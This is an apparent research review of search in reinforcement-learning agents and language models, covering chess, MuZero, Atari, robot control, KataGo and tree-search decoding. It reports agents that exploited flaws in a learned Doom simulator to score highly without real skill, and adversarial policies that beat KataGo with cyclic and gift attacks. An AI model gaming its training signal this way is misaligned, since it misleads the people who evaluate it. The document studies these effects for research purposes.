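Ruoss and colleagues took this trade to its limit by doing all the search before the first game. They collected 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one machine. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. During play, the network scores each legal move once, and the program picks the move with the highest score without examining the opponent's replies.

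The largest network, with 270 million parameters, had a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess. Its rating against other programs there was only 2,299, which is the figure to compare with the tournament ratings above. By that comparison, the network is level with Leela's policy alone, 171 points below AlphaZero with search, and 412 points below the Stockfish setting used to label its data.

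Memorisation can't explain this strength, because the network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles and only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data. It had learned to approximate the results of a search well. It is still unclear how a network can do this in one pass. Eric Jang, who has built a strong Go program, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he finds it "very mysterious" that a ten-layer network can approximate such a deep search.

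The approximation is incomplete, and larger networks may not close the gap. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters raised the tournament rating by 234 points, but then doubling the size added only 40. Part of the remaining gap may arise because the network sees only the current position, not the moves that led to it, so it can't recognise a draw by repetition. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that closing the gap may require a different architecture or better training.

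The experiment shows that a program can play strongly without search, but it doesn't show that one can be trained without it, because a search-based engine produced the training labels. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the project as distilling a search-based algorithm rather than optimising for playing strength. Even a model that matched the labels perfectly would play only as well as that engine.

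### Removing search from MuZero one use at a time

To separate the uses of search, an experiment has to remove it from training as well as from play. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, did this with MuZero. They used eight tasks:

- the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero
- Minipacman, a simpler maze game
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes
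- Go on a 9×9 board
- three control tasks with simulated bodies, called Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid

Search can supply the policy's training targets, choose actions during training, and choose actions during play. Hamrick and colleagues trained versions of MuZero that used search for different combinations of these purposes, and rescaled the scores so that an untrained network got 0% and full MuZero got 100%.

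| Training targets | Actions in training | Actions in play | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step lookahead | Policy | Policy | 46.7% |
| One-step lookahead | Search | Policy | 66.7% |
| Full search | Policy | Policy | 68.5% |
| Full search | Search | Policy | 90.3% |
| Full search | Search | Search | 100% |

Search during training raised the median score by 43.6 points, and search during play added another 9.7. Better training targets mattered more than better data in Cheetah, Sokoban and Go, but less in the other five tasks. In Hero and Minipacman, the version that used search only to choose actions during training did better than all the others, including full MuZero.

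Search during play was crucial in two tasks, Acrobot and Go. In Acrobot, the program has to swing up a two-jointed pendulum and gets a reward only when it succeeds. Go needs precise lookahead against an opponent, which is consistent with the large gap between AlphaGo Zero's ratings with and without search. Search during play made little difference in Sokoban, although Sokoban also seems to need careful planning. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments may not require much sophisticated reasoning.

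The search used in training could also be shallow. Limiting it to two steps ahead still produced a reasonably strong policy, even in Sokoban and Go, and two simulations per move were enough for Ms. Pacman. More simulations generally helped, but too many made the trained policy worse in several tasks.

After training, Hamrick and colleagues increased the search during play to 625 simulations, up from the usual 10 to 50. Across the seven tasks other than Go, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number. They suspected that errors in the learned dynamics model accumulated over longer simulated sequences.

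To check, they replaced the learned model with an exact simulator. The decline mostly disappeared, but the median gain over the usual budget was still only about 2 points. Ms. Pacman was an exception, where the score at 625 simulations was more than double the usual score. Some of that gain may come from an unfair advantage, because the simulator contained information that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again.

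In Minipacman mazes not seen in training, scores fell sharply beyond 125 simulations when search used the learned model. With an exact simulator, the decline came later but had appeared by 3,125 simulations. Since the simulator makes no prediction errors, some of the errors must have come from the policy or the value function.

Breadth-first search, which ignores the policy's preferences and tries every action at one level before going deeper, made this problem much worse. Sokoban has five actions, so with five simulations the program evaluates each action once and picks the one with the highest value. It did substantially worse than the policy alone, even with the exact simulator. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the value function is probably less accurate after actions that the policy rarely takes. The same kind of one-step comparison improved on the policy in both chess programs above,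 so this weakness isn't inevitable.

### Where MuZero's model can be trusted

MuZero's dynamics model has a similar weakness. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 80 MuZero programs on three tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), and bouncing a ball to break bricks (the Atari game Breakout).

They started from real situations and compared the rewards that the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards that the same actions actually earned. If r is an actual reward, u a predicted one and h the number of steps, the error is

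$$\left|\;\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_{t+k}\;\right|$$

where γ is the usual discount on later rewards. This measure leaves out the value function, so it tests only the learned model.

The error was close to zero for one or two steps but grew steadily over more steps, even when the program that had generated the training data chose the actions. He et al. then tested every possible sequence of four actions (eight in Cart Pole). The less likely the program was to take a sequence, the larger the error tended to be.

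A program that is still improving needs a model that can accurately evaluate policies better than its own. If the model wrongly predicts that a better policy will do badly, a deeper search can't find that policy. He et al. saved each program at several stages of training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better, later policies.

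He and colleagues next measured how this affects planning. They replaced the value function with random play inside the model, and ran the search either guided by the learned policy or with every action equally likely. Without the policy, search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics. With the policy, search did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

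The gap between guided and unguided search shrank quickly with more simulations when the planner used the true dynamics, but not when it used the learned model. This suggests that the policy does more than save search time. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues measured the model's prediction error along the paths that each search followed. The guided search stayed closer to the policy, as measured by KL divergence, and had lower prediction error.

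These tests probably understate what MuZero can do, because removing the value function forced the planner to rely on much longer simulated sequences. With the value function in place, search during play clearly beat the policy alone throughout training on all three tasks, whereas Hamrick and colleagues found only a small benefit in most of their tasks. One possible reason for the difference, which He and colleagues mention, is that a policy trained to near-perfection leaves little for search to improve.

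A different training method might produce a model that generalises better. He and colleagues suggest that also training MuZero's model to reconstruct its observations could help when data are scarce, but the evidence so far isn't encouraging. Hamrick and colleagues had already tried this and found a slightly more accurate model but similar results overall. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) varied the weight of a similar objective in Go and Breakout and found no clear trend in playing strength.

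The policy also protects a short search better than a long one, because the penalty Grill and colleagues identified weakens as the search runs longer. This may help explain why MuZero did worse with 625 simulations than with its usual number, although neither study tested this directly.

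## Does search correct errors in a value function or amplify them?

Search can do either. When it reaches a real reward or the end of a game, the exact result replaces the value function's estimate. When it stops sooner, it only compares estimates, and it is more likely to choose states that the value function overrates. In video games and robot control, these choices can make an agent perform worse than it would without search. Go programs gain far more from search, but even a superhuman program running ten million simulations per move can lose to a weak opponent.

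### Exploiting a learned simulator

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent for a version of the video game Doom entirely inside a learned simulator. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. One network compressed each video frame into a short code. A second network, trained on recordings of random play, predicted the next code and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then tried many versions of a small controller in the simulator and moved towards those that survived longest.

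A temperature setting controls how random the simulator's predictions are.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures survived almost to the limit in the simulator, but in the real game they did no better than random play, which scores about 210. In early experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber saw a controller move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, or made a fireball vanish as it formed.

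More randomness made such tricks less reliable, and the real score rose well above 750, the threshold for solving the task. But scores in the simulator fell with every increase in temperature, so finding the best setting required tests in the real game.

The evolutionary algorithm searched during training by comparing controllers on their simulated scores, much as best-of-N compares answers. These controllers didn't plan while playing.

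### Rewards for states that can't occur

A reward function that makes no mistakes in the real world can also give wrong rewards in a flawed simulator. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) shows this with a game called Shooter, in which a ship fires at three targets. Each shot costs 1 point, a hit in the centre of a target earns 20, and any other hit earns 10. The dynamics model predicts each pixel of the next image from a 7-by-5-pixel patch of the current one. For some pixels of a target, the patch doesn't include the bullet just below the target, so the model predicts a garbled explosion that never appears in the real game.

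A reward function could assign any reward to this garbled image and still be correct for every image in the real game. For planning, 20 would be best, because the image stands for a hit in the centre. If the reward function assigns it 0, the planner predicts only the penalty for firing and has no reason to shoot.

Talvitie derives a bound that takes this into account. Imagine running the model and the real environment side by side with the same actions. Let s_t be the real state at step t and z_t the model's state, with R the real reward and R̂ the predicted one. The average error in the planner's T-step value estimates is then at most

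$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\; \mathbb{E}\left|\,R(s_t,a_t) - \hat R(z_t,a_t)\,\right|$$

where γ is the discount. The proof assumes that the environment has no randomness and that the planner's simulations choose actions without looking at the state, for example at random.

If the garbled explosion appears at the third step with a predicted reward of 20, it adds nothing to this bound, even though the picture is wrong. If the predicted reward is 0, it adds 20γ². Earlier bounds effectively assumed the largest possible reward error whenever the model produced a wrong state.

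The bound suggests training the reward model on the states that the dynamics model predicts, errors included, each paired with the reward that the real environment gave at the same step. Talvitie reports that when the dynamics model is flawed, this training can improve control dramatically, while planning with a "perfect" reward function can fail completely.

### Search with an exact simulator

Removing the simulator's errors doesn't solve the problem if the value function also has errors. Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, took publicly available Atari agents that had learned to play without search. Each agent had a network that estimated the value of every action. They then added a search that used the actual game emulator to try every sequence of d actions. For each sequence, the search added up the real rewards and used the network to estimate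 the value of the last state.

The search often lowered the agents' scores, in some cases to the level of random play. Scores dropped most when the search went only one step ahead.

They show how this happens in one frame of Breakout, where the ball is dropping and the agent should move left. The network's direct estimates correctly rate "left" highest. But when the search looks one step ahead, the network gives the state after "left" the lowest value of the four, so the agent moves right. That low value is roughly correct, because the agent is about to lose. The network overestimates the other three states because the trained agent nearly always moves left here, so the network has seldom learned from the alternatives.

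In Breakout, the one-step search agreed with the original agent in only 18% of states. In Frostbite, which has 18 possible actions, it agreed in 2%.

Hallak and colleagues explain the drop with a version of the optimizer's curse. Let σ_o be the standard deviation of the network's errors after the agent's usual action, and σ_e the larger standard deviation after any other action. With A actions and a search of depth d, the other actions get an undeserved bonus of approximately

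$$\gamma^d\left[\sqrt{2\log A}\left(\sigma_e\sqrt{d} - \sigma_o\sqrt{d-1}\right) - \frac{\sigma_e-\sigma_o}{2}\right]$$

Suppose σ_o is 1, σ_e is 2, and all actions are equally good. In Frostbite, a two-step search compares the highest of 18 value estimates for sequences that begin with the usual action to the highest of 306 for sequences that begin with another action. On average, the first is too high by about 1.8 and the second by about 5.8, so the search favors unfamiliar actions by about 4. With Breakout's four actions, the difference is about 2.2.

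The formula doesn't fully explain why the one-step search did worst. Hallak and colleagues point to the factor γ^d, which reduces the weight of the network's estimate in deeper searches. But with a typical discount of 0.99, γ^d√d keeps growing until a depth of about 50. A more likely reason is that deeper searches include more real rewards, which the analysis assumes are uninformative.

Their remedy subtracts an estimate of the bonus, scaled by a tuned constant, from every sequence that doesn't begin with the agent's usual action. With this correction, scores rose steadily with depth, and at depth 4 they were often more than double the scores without search. One game, Asteroids, needed no correction.

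### One search procedure, opposite results

Robot controllers often search throughout training, so their value functions can learn from what the search does. Chang and colleagues found that this can still go wrong. They compared the MPC method TD-MPC2 with MR.Q, which learns a similar dynamics model but uses it only to shape its internal representation of states and actions. MR.Q normally takes its actions straight from its policy. Because the methods are so similar, the researchers could add TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q and remove it from TD-MPC2.

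This search starts with action sequences, some random and some drawn from the policy. It scores them with the dynamics model and the value function, draws new sequences based on the best ones, and repeats. Finally, it picks one sequence, favouring those with high scores.

On 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the maximum score is 1,000, the search raised TD-MPC2's score on 11 and lowered MR.Q's on all 12. Model accuracy doesn't explain the difference. In the task of making a simulated humanoid stand, the predictions that guided the search had an average error of 4.0 for MR.Q and 41.2 for TD-MPC2, yet the search lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234.

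Search can harm TD-MPC2 too. On five tasks from Gym, another set of simulated bodies, search lowered each method's score on four of them. MR.Q's average across the five fell from 1.46 to 0.67, where 1 is the score of TD3, an older algorithm.

### How the value function becomes too optimistic

Both methods train a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. The training target is

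$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

where r is the reward received, s′ is the next state, and π(s′) is the action that the policy would take there. If search chooses the actions during training, overestimates can build up as follows:

1. In state s, the planner takes action a and receives reward r. The environment moves to state s′.
2. In s′, the planner takes an action that usually differs from π(s′). The data record what followed the planner's action, not what would have followed the policy's.
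3. The target for the first action still uses the estimated value of π(s′), which the data can't check.
4. Training also moves the policy towards actions with high estimated values, so π(s′) tends to be an action that the value function overrates.
5. This overestimate enters the target for the action in s, and later updates pass it on to the actions before that.
6. The planner uses the same value function to score the ends of its plans, so it favours plans that lead to overrated states.

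If the policy controlled the robot, it would try the overrated action and receive less reward than predicted, and training would lower the estimate. This correction rarely happens when the planner is in control.

Small errors can grow large this way. If the policy's choice of action adds 0.1 to the estimate at every step and γ is 0.99, the total overestimate approaches 9.9. Calculating the targets with search would remove the mismatch, but each update would then need 256 searches, one for each sample.

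Chang and colleagues compared the value estimates with the rewards the agents later earned. Adding search to MR.Q raised overestimation in nearly every task. Search helped MR.Q only in Gym's Ant task, where overestimation was lowest. TD-MPC2 generally overestimated less, but it still overestimated heavily on the tasks where search harmed it.

This pattern doesn't prove that overestimation caused the poor results. The measure subtracts the planner's actual rewards from the estimate, so a planner that does badly for any reason will make the estimate look too high. A better test is to reduce the overestimation and see whether search starts to help.

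### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

Chang and colleagues did this with a new method, MRS.Q, which adds the search to MR.Q and trains ten value functions instead of two. It uses the lowest of the ten estimates both in the training targets and at the end of each plan.

The minimum helps because separately initialised networks tend to agree on familiar actions and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Suppose a familiar action is worth 10, and its ten estimates average 10 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest will be about 9.85. An unfamiliar action is worth only 8, but its estimates average 12 with a standard deviation of 2, so the lowest will be about 8.9. A planner that used the average would pick the unfamiliar action, while one that used the minimum would pick the familiar one. The minimum offers no protection if all ten networks overrate an action by the same amount.

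The table gives average scores after a million training steps. Gym scores are relative to TD3, and the others are raw scores divided by 1,000. HumanoidBench is a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, which is harder to control in the versions with hands.

| Method | Search | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | No | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
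| MR.Q with search | Yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| BMPC | Yes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | Yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q had the highest average on three of the four benchmarks, but its lead is clear only on the tasks with hands. On Gym its confidence interval overlaps that of MR.Q without search, and on the tasks without hands it overlaps TD-MPC2's. On the Control Suite it did worse than both MR.Q without search and BMPC, a version of TD-MPC2 that trains the policy to stay close to the search's choices. Chang and colleagues argue against BMPC's approach because the search's choices change much faster during training than the policy's do, which makes them an unstable target.

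Further tests support the explanation based on overestimation, at least for MR.Q. With two value functions instead of ten, the Gym score of MRS.Q fell by 0.63, to well below that of MR.Q without search. The score fell by 0.33 when the search used the average estimate at the end of each plan and training still used the minimum. Neither change had much effect on the Control Suite, where rewards are frequent and episodes don't end early.

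The evidence for TD-MPC2 is weaker. Taking the minimum over ten value functions raised its Gym score by only 0.07, which is within the margin of error, so something else must explain most of its poor results there.

### Wrong values behind correct moves

AlphaZero avoids much of this mismatch by training its value function on games played with search, but the value function can still be wrong about positions that rarely come up. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) trains AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a game small enough to check the value function in every legal position.

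The program learned to play perfectly, but its value function confidently predicted defeat in some winning positions and victory in some losing ones. The errors were largest in positions the program had rarely or never visited in training. In many cases the policy still picked the winning move, because AlphaZero's loss function trains the policy and the value separately and doesn't require them to agree.

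Grupen and colleagues measure this disagreement by turning the value function into a policy of its own. If v_a is the estimated value of the position after move a, the value-based policy is

$$\pi_v(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{\sum_b e^{v_b}}$$

The disagreement is the KL divergence of AlphaZero's usual policy from π_v. This measure slightly exaggerates the disagreement because values lie between −1 and 1, so π_v can favour a winning move over a losing one by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. With one winning move and three losing ones, the disagreement between a perfect policy and a perfect value function would still be 0.34. On difficult endgame positions in a 4×4 version of tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero's disagreement averaged 1.41.

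To find such positions, the experimenters made a trained program repeatedly play the move that its own search rated least likely. This took it to positions that normal self-play avoids. In Connect Four, this method produced 52,768 endgame positions where the value function's squared error was above 1, out of a maximum of 4.

During training, their remedy sometimes has the program choose moves with its value function instead of its search, so that the value function's mistakes affect play. For each position, it also adds to the training data the rotated, reflected or colour-swapped version whose estimated value differs most from the original's. In tic-tac-toe, this reduced the share of positions with large errors to 0.6%, about a seventh of AlphaZero's.

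### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

Programs rarely reach misjudged positions by accident, but an opponent can seek them out. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker learned much as AlphaZero does, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than itself. In its tree search, the attacker used KataGo's own policy network to model KataGo's replies. It first trained against early versions of KataGo without search, then faced stronger versions and later more search as it started to win.

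The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained a new attacker. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, which they call the cyclic attack.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
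|---|---|---|
| No search, with the passing rule | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096, with the passing rule | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096, without the passing rule | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million, without the passing rule | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million, without the passing rule | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 simulations is much stronger than the best human players. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The figures for the two largest searches have a margin of error of more than 10 percentage points because each comes from only 50 games.

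The attacker loses to human amateurs at Go. Training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

Timbers and colleagues (2022) used a similar method to exploit weaknesses like KataGo's in a replica of AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, this attacker won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it ran 800 simulations per move.

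### Why looking ahead helps only partly

In games it loses to the cyclic attack, KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game. That confidence often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

A search can correct the prediction if it reaches the capture, or gets close enough for the network to detect the danger. Until then, nearly every position in the search contains the same ring, and the network makes the same mistake about each, so averaging the evaluations doesn't help.

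Extra simulations also add little depth to the search. If the search seriously considers three moves in each position, going from 4,096 simulations to 10 million, about 2,400 times as many, lets it look only about seven moves further ahead. That would save KataGo in some games but not in those where it needed to avoid the ring earlier, which fits the gradual fall in the attacker's win rate.

### Training against the attack

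Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. This was enough to stop the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a later version that used search.

Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, using about half as much computing power as before. The attacker won 47% of 400 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, and 7 of 40 when KataGo ran 100,000. It still won by capturing a ring, but in a slightly different way.

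In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more of these positions. They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. Finally, they trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of network from KataGo's. New attackers found weaknesses in all three defences.

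| Defended program | New attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
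| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attack became less effective as KataGo searched more.

The nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat. In each round it learned to win more than 95% of its games against the previous attacker. The separately trained attacker, which used less than 5% of KataGo's computing power, almost always lost once KataGo ran 4,096 simulations. The attacker from the final round, which used 26%, kept winning even when KataGo ran many more. Both attackers still relied on rings, but varied the ring's size and the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a human defender. Tseng and colleagues conclude that KataGo had not learned a general rule that covers all rings.

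KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network like KataGo's, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, might learn a local test for whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. The transformer experiment tested this explanation, and the transformer's defeat shows that convolution isn't the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a likely cause. They also report that Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two kinds of network and found the result more robust on a set of cyclic positions, though still vulnerable.

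### What decides whether search helps

Exact rules can't fully explain why search succeeds in Go, because the Atari agents that Hallak and colleagues tested also searched with an exact simulator, and many got worse. Exact rules correct a value function only if the search reaches a real outcome or the value function later learns from one.

Training with search seems to matter more. In a separate experiment, Hallak and colleagues trained Atari agents from scratch with search choosing every action, without their correction. After two days of training on the same hardware, agents that searched four steps ahead outscored those that searched one step ahead in all five reported games, including by 2,550 to 675 in Space Invaders. These agents could learn from their search's mistakes, whereas the agents trained without search had fixed value functions and could repeat the same mistake indefinitely.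 MR.Q with search did keep learning, but its targets relied on actions it seldom took.

Self-play gives a program much less protection against a different opponent who looks for its mistakes. If KataGo misjudges rings of stones, so does its opponent in self-play, which then doesn't exploit the mistake. So a high win rate in normal play doesn't show that the value function is accurate in the positions a different opponent would aim for.

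Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of opponents, but finding them takes a lot of computing power. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them.

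## Does search guided by learned scores improve language models?

A small language model usually gives better answers when a learned score guides a search than when it writes a single answer. But the search generates far more text, and simpler methods that generate as much text often achieve much of the gain. As the amount of text grows, errors in the score can make guided search perform worse than repeated sampling.

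### Turning text into a tree

In Go, a state is a board position and an action is a legal move. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is either the next token or a whole step, such as a sentence or a line of algebra. The reward normally comes only when the text is complete, so the search scores unfinished text with a process reward model (PRM) or a value function and uses an outcome model only on complete text.

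Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, compare tokens and solution steps as actions in the search. Searching over tokens makes the tree very deep and wide. Their larger model, LLaMA 2, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, while Go has at most 362 possible moves. Even if the search considers only the 50 most probable tokens at each point, there are about 10¹⁰⁹ possible continuations of 64 tokens. The tree is much smaller when each action is a step, with about 1.7 million paths for an eight-step solution with six candidates at each point.

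No program can list every possible sentence, so a language model's search samples a few and never considers the rest. AlphaZero's search eventually tries every legal move, but in a language model's search, extra simulations can't recover a step that the policy never sampled. If each sample has a 5% chance of being the right step, six samples miss it 74% of the time and fifty miss it 8% of the time.

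Feng and colleagues' results on Game24, a puzzle where the goal is to combine four numbers to make 24, fit this pattern. An AlphaZero-style search solved 41.6% of the puzzles with up to 6 candidates at each point, 63.3% with 20, and 74.5% with 50.

### PPO-MCTS and the discarded value network

PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, trains a value network alongside the policy, but engineers usually discard that network after training. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept it and used it to guide a tree search over tokens, which they named PPO-MCTS. Before writing each token, the program runs a fixed number of AlphaZero-style simulations, then chooses the token according to visit counts. When the search reaches a new text, it adds only the policy's most probable next tokens as branches. The value averages include the per-token KL penalty from PPO training.

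Liu and colleagues started untried tokens at their parent's value instead of zero, which AlphaZero-style programs often use. This keeps the search from getting stuck on the first token it tries, which can happen with a starting value of zero because PPO's values can be in the tens. If the first token tried has a value of 10 and another token has a prior of 30%, then with an exploration constant of 1.5 and a starting value of zero, the other token's score would take nearly 500 simulations to reach 10. The program ran at most 50, so it would keep following the first token.

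The largest gains came in a task where the model had to continue a negative text positively or a positive text negatively. The search raised the success rate from 52% to 87% for positive continuations and from 65% to 91% for negative ones. Human judges also preferred the texts produced with search. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, the search cut the average worst-case toxicity by 34%. For a chatbot trained to be helpful and harmless, human judges preferred the answers produced with search by only 5 percentage points.

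Best-of-50 produced no clear gain on the sentiment task, with success rates of 51% and 66%. This is surprising because fifty attempts by a policy that succeeds about half the time should usually include a success, unless the successes are concentrated on certain prompts. But the value network was also used to choose among the fifty samples, and it apparently ranked finished texts poorly, so the result is only weak evidence that tree search beats best-of-N selection that uses a proper reward model.

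The chatbot experiment shows why partial texts need their own scorer. The policy's average reward was 1.72 without search and 1.75 when the search used the value network. When the reward model replaced the value network, the average was 1.70. The same reward model supplied the final score, but the search applied it to partial texts.

Liu and colleagues' simple estimate is that searching with S simulations per token makes generation 2S times slower, or 100 times slower with 50 simulations. Reusing parts of the tree reduces the slowdown.

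### TS-LLM and a value function trained for search

Feng and colleagues built TS-LLM, a system that doesn't depend on PPO. They fine-tuned a language model on worked examples, then had it write many solutions to the training problems. They trained a second network to predict, from each partial solution, whether the final answer would be right. This network also served as the outcome model for finished solutions.

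The tests covered several search methods that use these scores. The one closest to AlphaZero's can't return to an earlier step once it has chosen the next one. Another restarts every simulation from the beginning of the answer. The simplest moves to the candidate step with the highest value.

Earlier systems prompted a language model to grade partial solutions. Feng and colleagues compared that approach with their trained value function, using the same 7-billion-parameter policy and the same kind of search in both cases.

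| Scorer | GSM8K | Game24 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 41.4% | 12.7% |
| The 7-billion-parameter base model, prompted | 37.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 45.8% | 21.0% |
| Trained value function | 52.5% | 64.8% |

Search guided by the prompted base model did worse than no search. The trained value function did much better than GPT-3.5, a far stronger model in general, probably because the value function had learned from this policy's successes and failures on these kinds of problems.

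When each action is a token, picking the candidate with the highest estimated value can substantially lower the reward. On a task where a small model wrote answers for a reward, this method scored −1.30, compared with 0.32 for ordinary decoding and 2.22 for the AlphaZero-style search with the same value function. The average reward of Liu and colleagues' chatbot fell from 1.72 to 0.89 when the value network alone chose among the most likely tokens. Tree search also uses the policy's probabilities and averages many value estimates, so a single inflated estimate has less influence on the choice.

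Feng and colleagues also ran one round of expert iteration, in which the policy learned from successful searches. Its accuracy on GSM8K without search rose from 41.4% to 47.9%. Fine-tuning on correct solutions from ordinary sampling, with no tree search, raised it almost as much, to 47.5%.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

Comparing search with a single answer exaggerates the value of search, because search generates several times as much text. Feng and colleagues therefore also tested a simple alternative that generates a similar amount of text. The policy writes several complete solutions, the outcome model scores each one, and the answer with the highest total score is chosen. For chess endgames, the comparison uses the best of the sampled candidates. The table gives the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

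| Task | One answer | AlphaZero-style search | Sampling with the outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.4% (98) | 51.9% (561) | 52.3% (500) |
| Game24 | 12.7% (76) | 63.3% (412) | 50.6% (684) |
| PrOntoQA (logical deduction) | 48.8% (92) | 99.4% (190) | 83.2% (273) |
| Chess endgames | 58.1% (37) | 96.9% (797) | 73.8% (782) |

Sampling achieved all of tree search's gain on GSM8K, three-quarters of it on Game24, about two-thirds on PrOntoQA and 40% in the chess endgames. Tree search kept an advantage on the other three tasks, including the chess endgames, which can require up to 50 moves. But more search didn't always help. On GSM8K, the version that restarted from the beginning used about 3,400 tokens and scored 47.8%, lower than the version that simply followed the value function and used 485 tokens.

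Generated tokens are only part of the cost, since a scorer has to read them. Wei and colleagues propose estimating the number of arithmetic operations as

$$C \approx 2P_{\text{policy}}T_{\text{policy}} + 2P_{\text{eval}}T_{\text{eval}} + C_{\text{verify}}$$

where P is a network's number of parameters, T is the number of tokens it processes, and C_verify is the cost of any other checks, such as running code. If a 7-billion-parameter policy writes 500 tokens and a scorer of the same size reads them, each network uses about 7 trillion operations. A plain majority vote, which picks the most common final answer, needs no scorer, so it can generate twice as many tokens for the same total.

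Wei and colleagues report that tree search on verifiable tasks often improves on greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, by 10% to 40%. Greedy decoding uses about the least computation of any available method, so these gains don't show that tree search is the best use of the extra computation.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compares methods by the computation they use and finds that the best choice depends strongly on how hard the prompt is. The study uses extra computation to search against a PRM or to adapt the model's distribution over answers to the prompt. Choosing the method and budget to suit each prompt made extra computation more than four times as efficient as best-of-N. This figure is for the whole adaptive strategy, not for search with a PRM alone.

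The same study also compared a small model with one 14 times larger, using the same total computation for each. Extra computation at answer time let the small model outperform the larger one on problems that the small model already solved some of the time.

### When guided search loses to repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how search performs as the budget grows. They used beam search with two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, which wrote eight possible next steps for each partial solution. Either a value function or a PRM scored the results. They compared this with repeated sampling, in which the model writes complete solutions independently and keeps them all.

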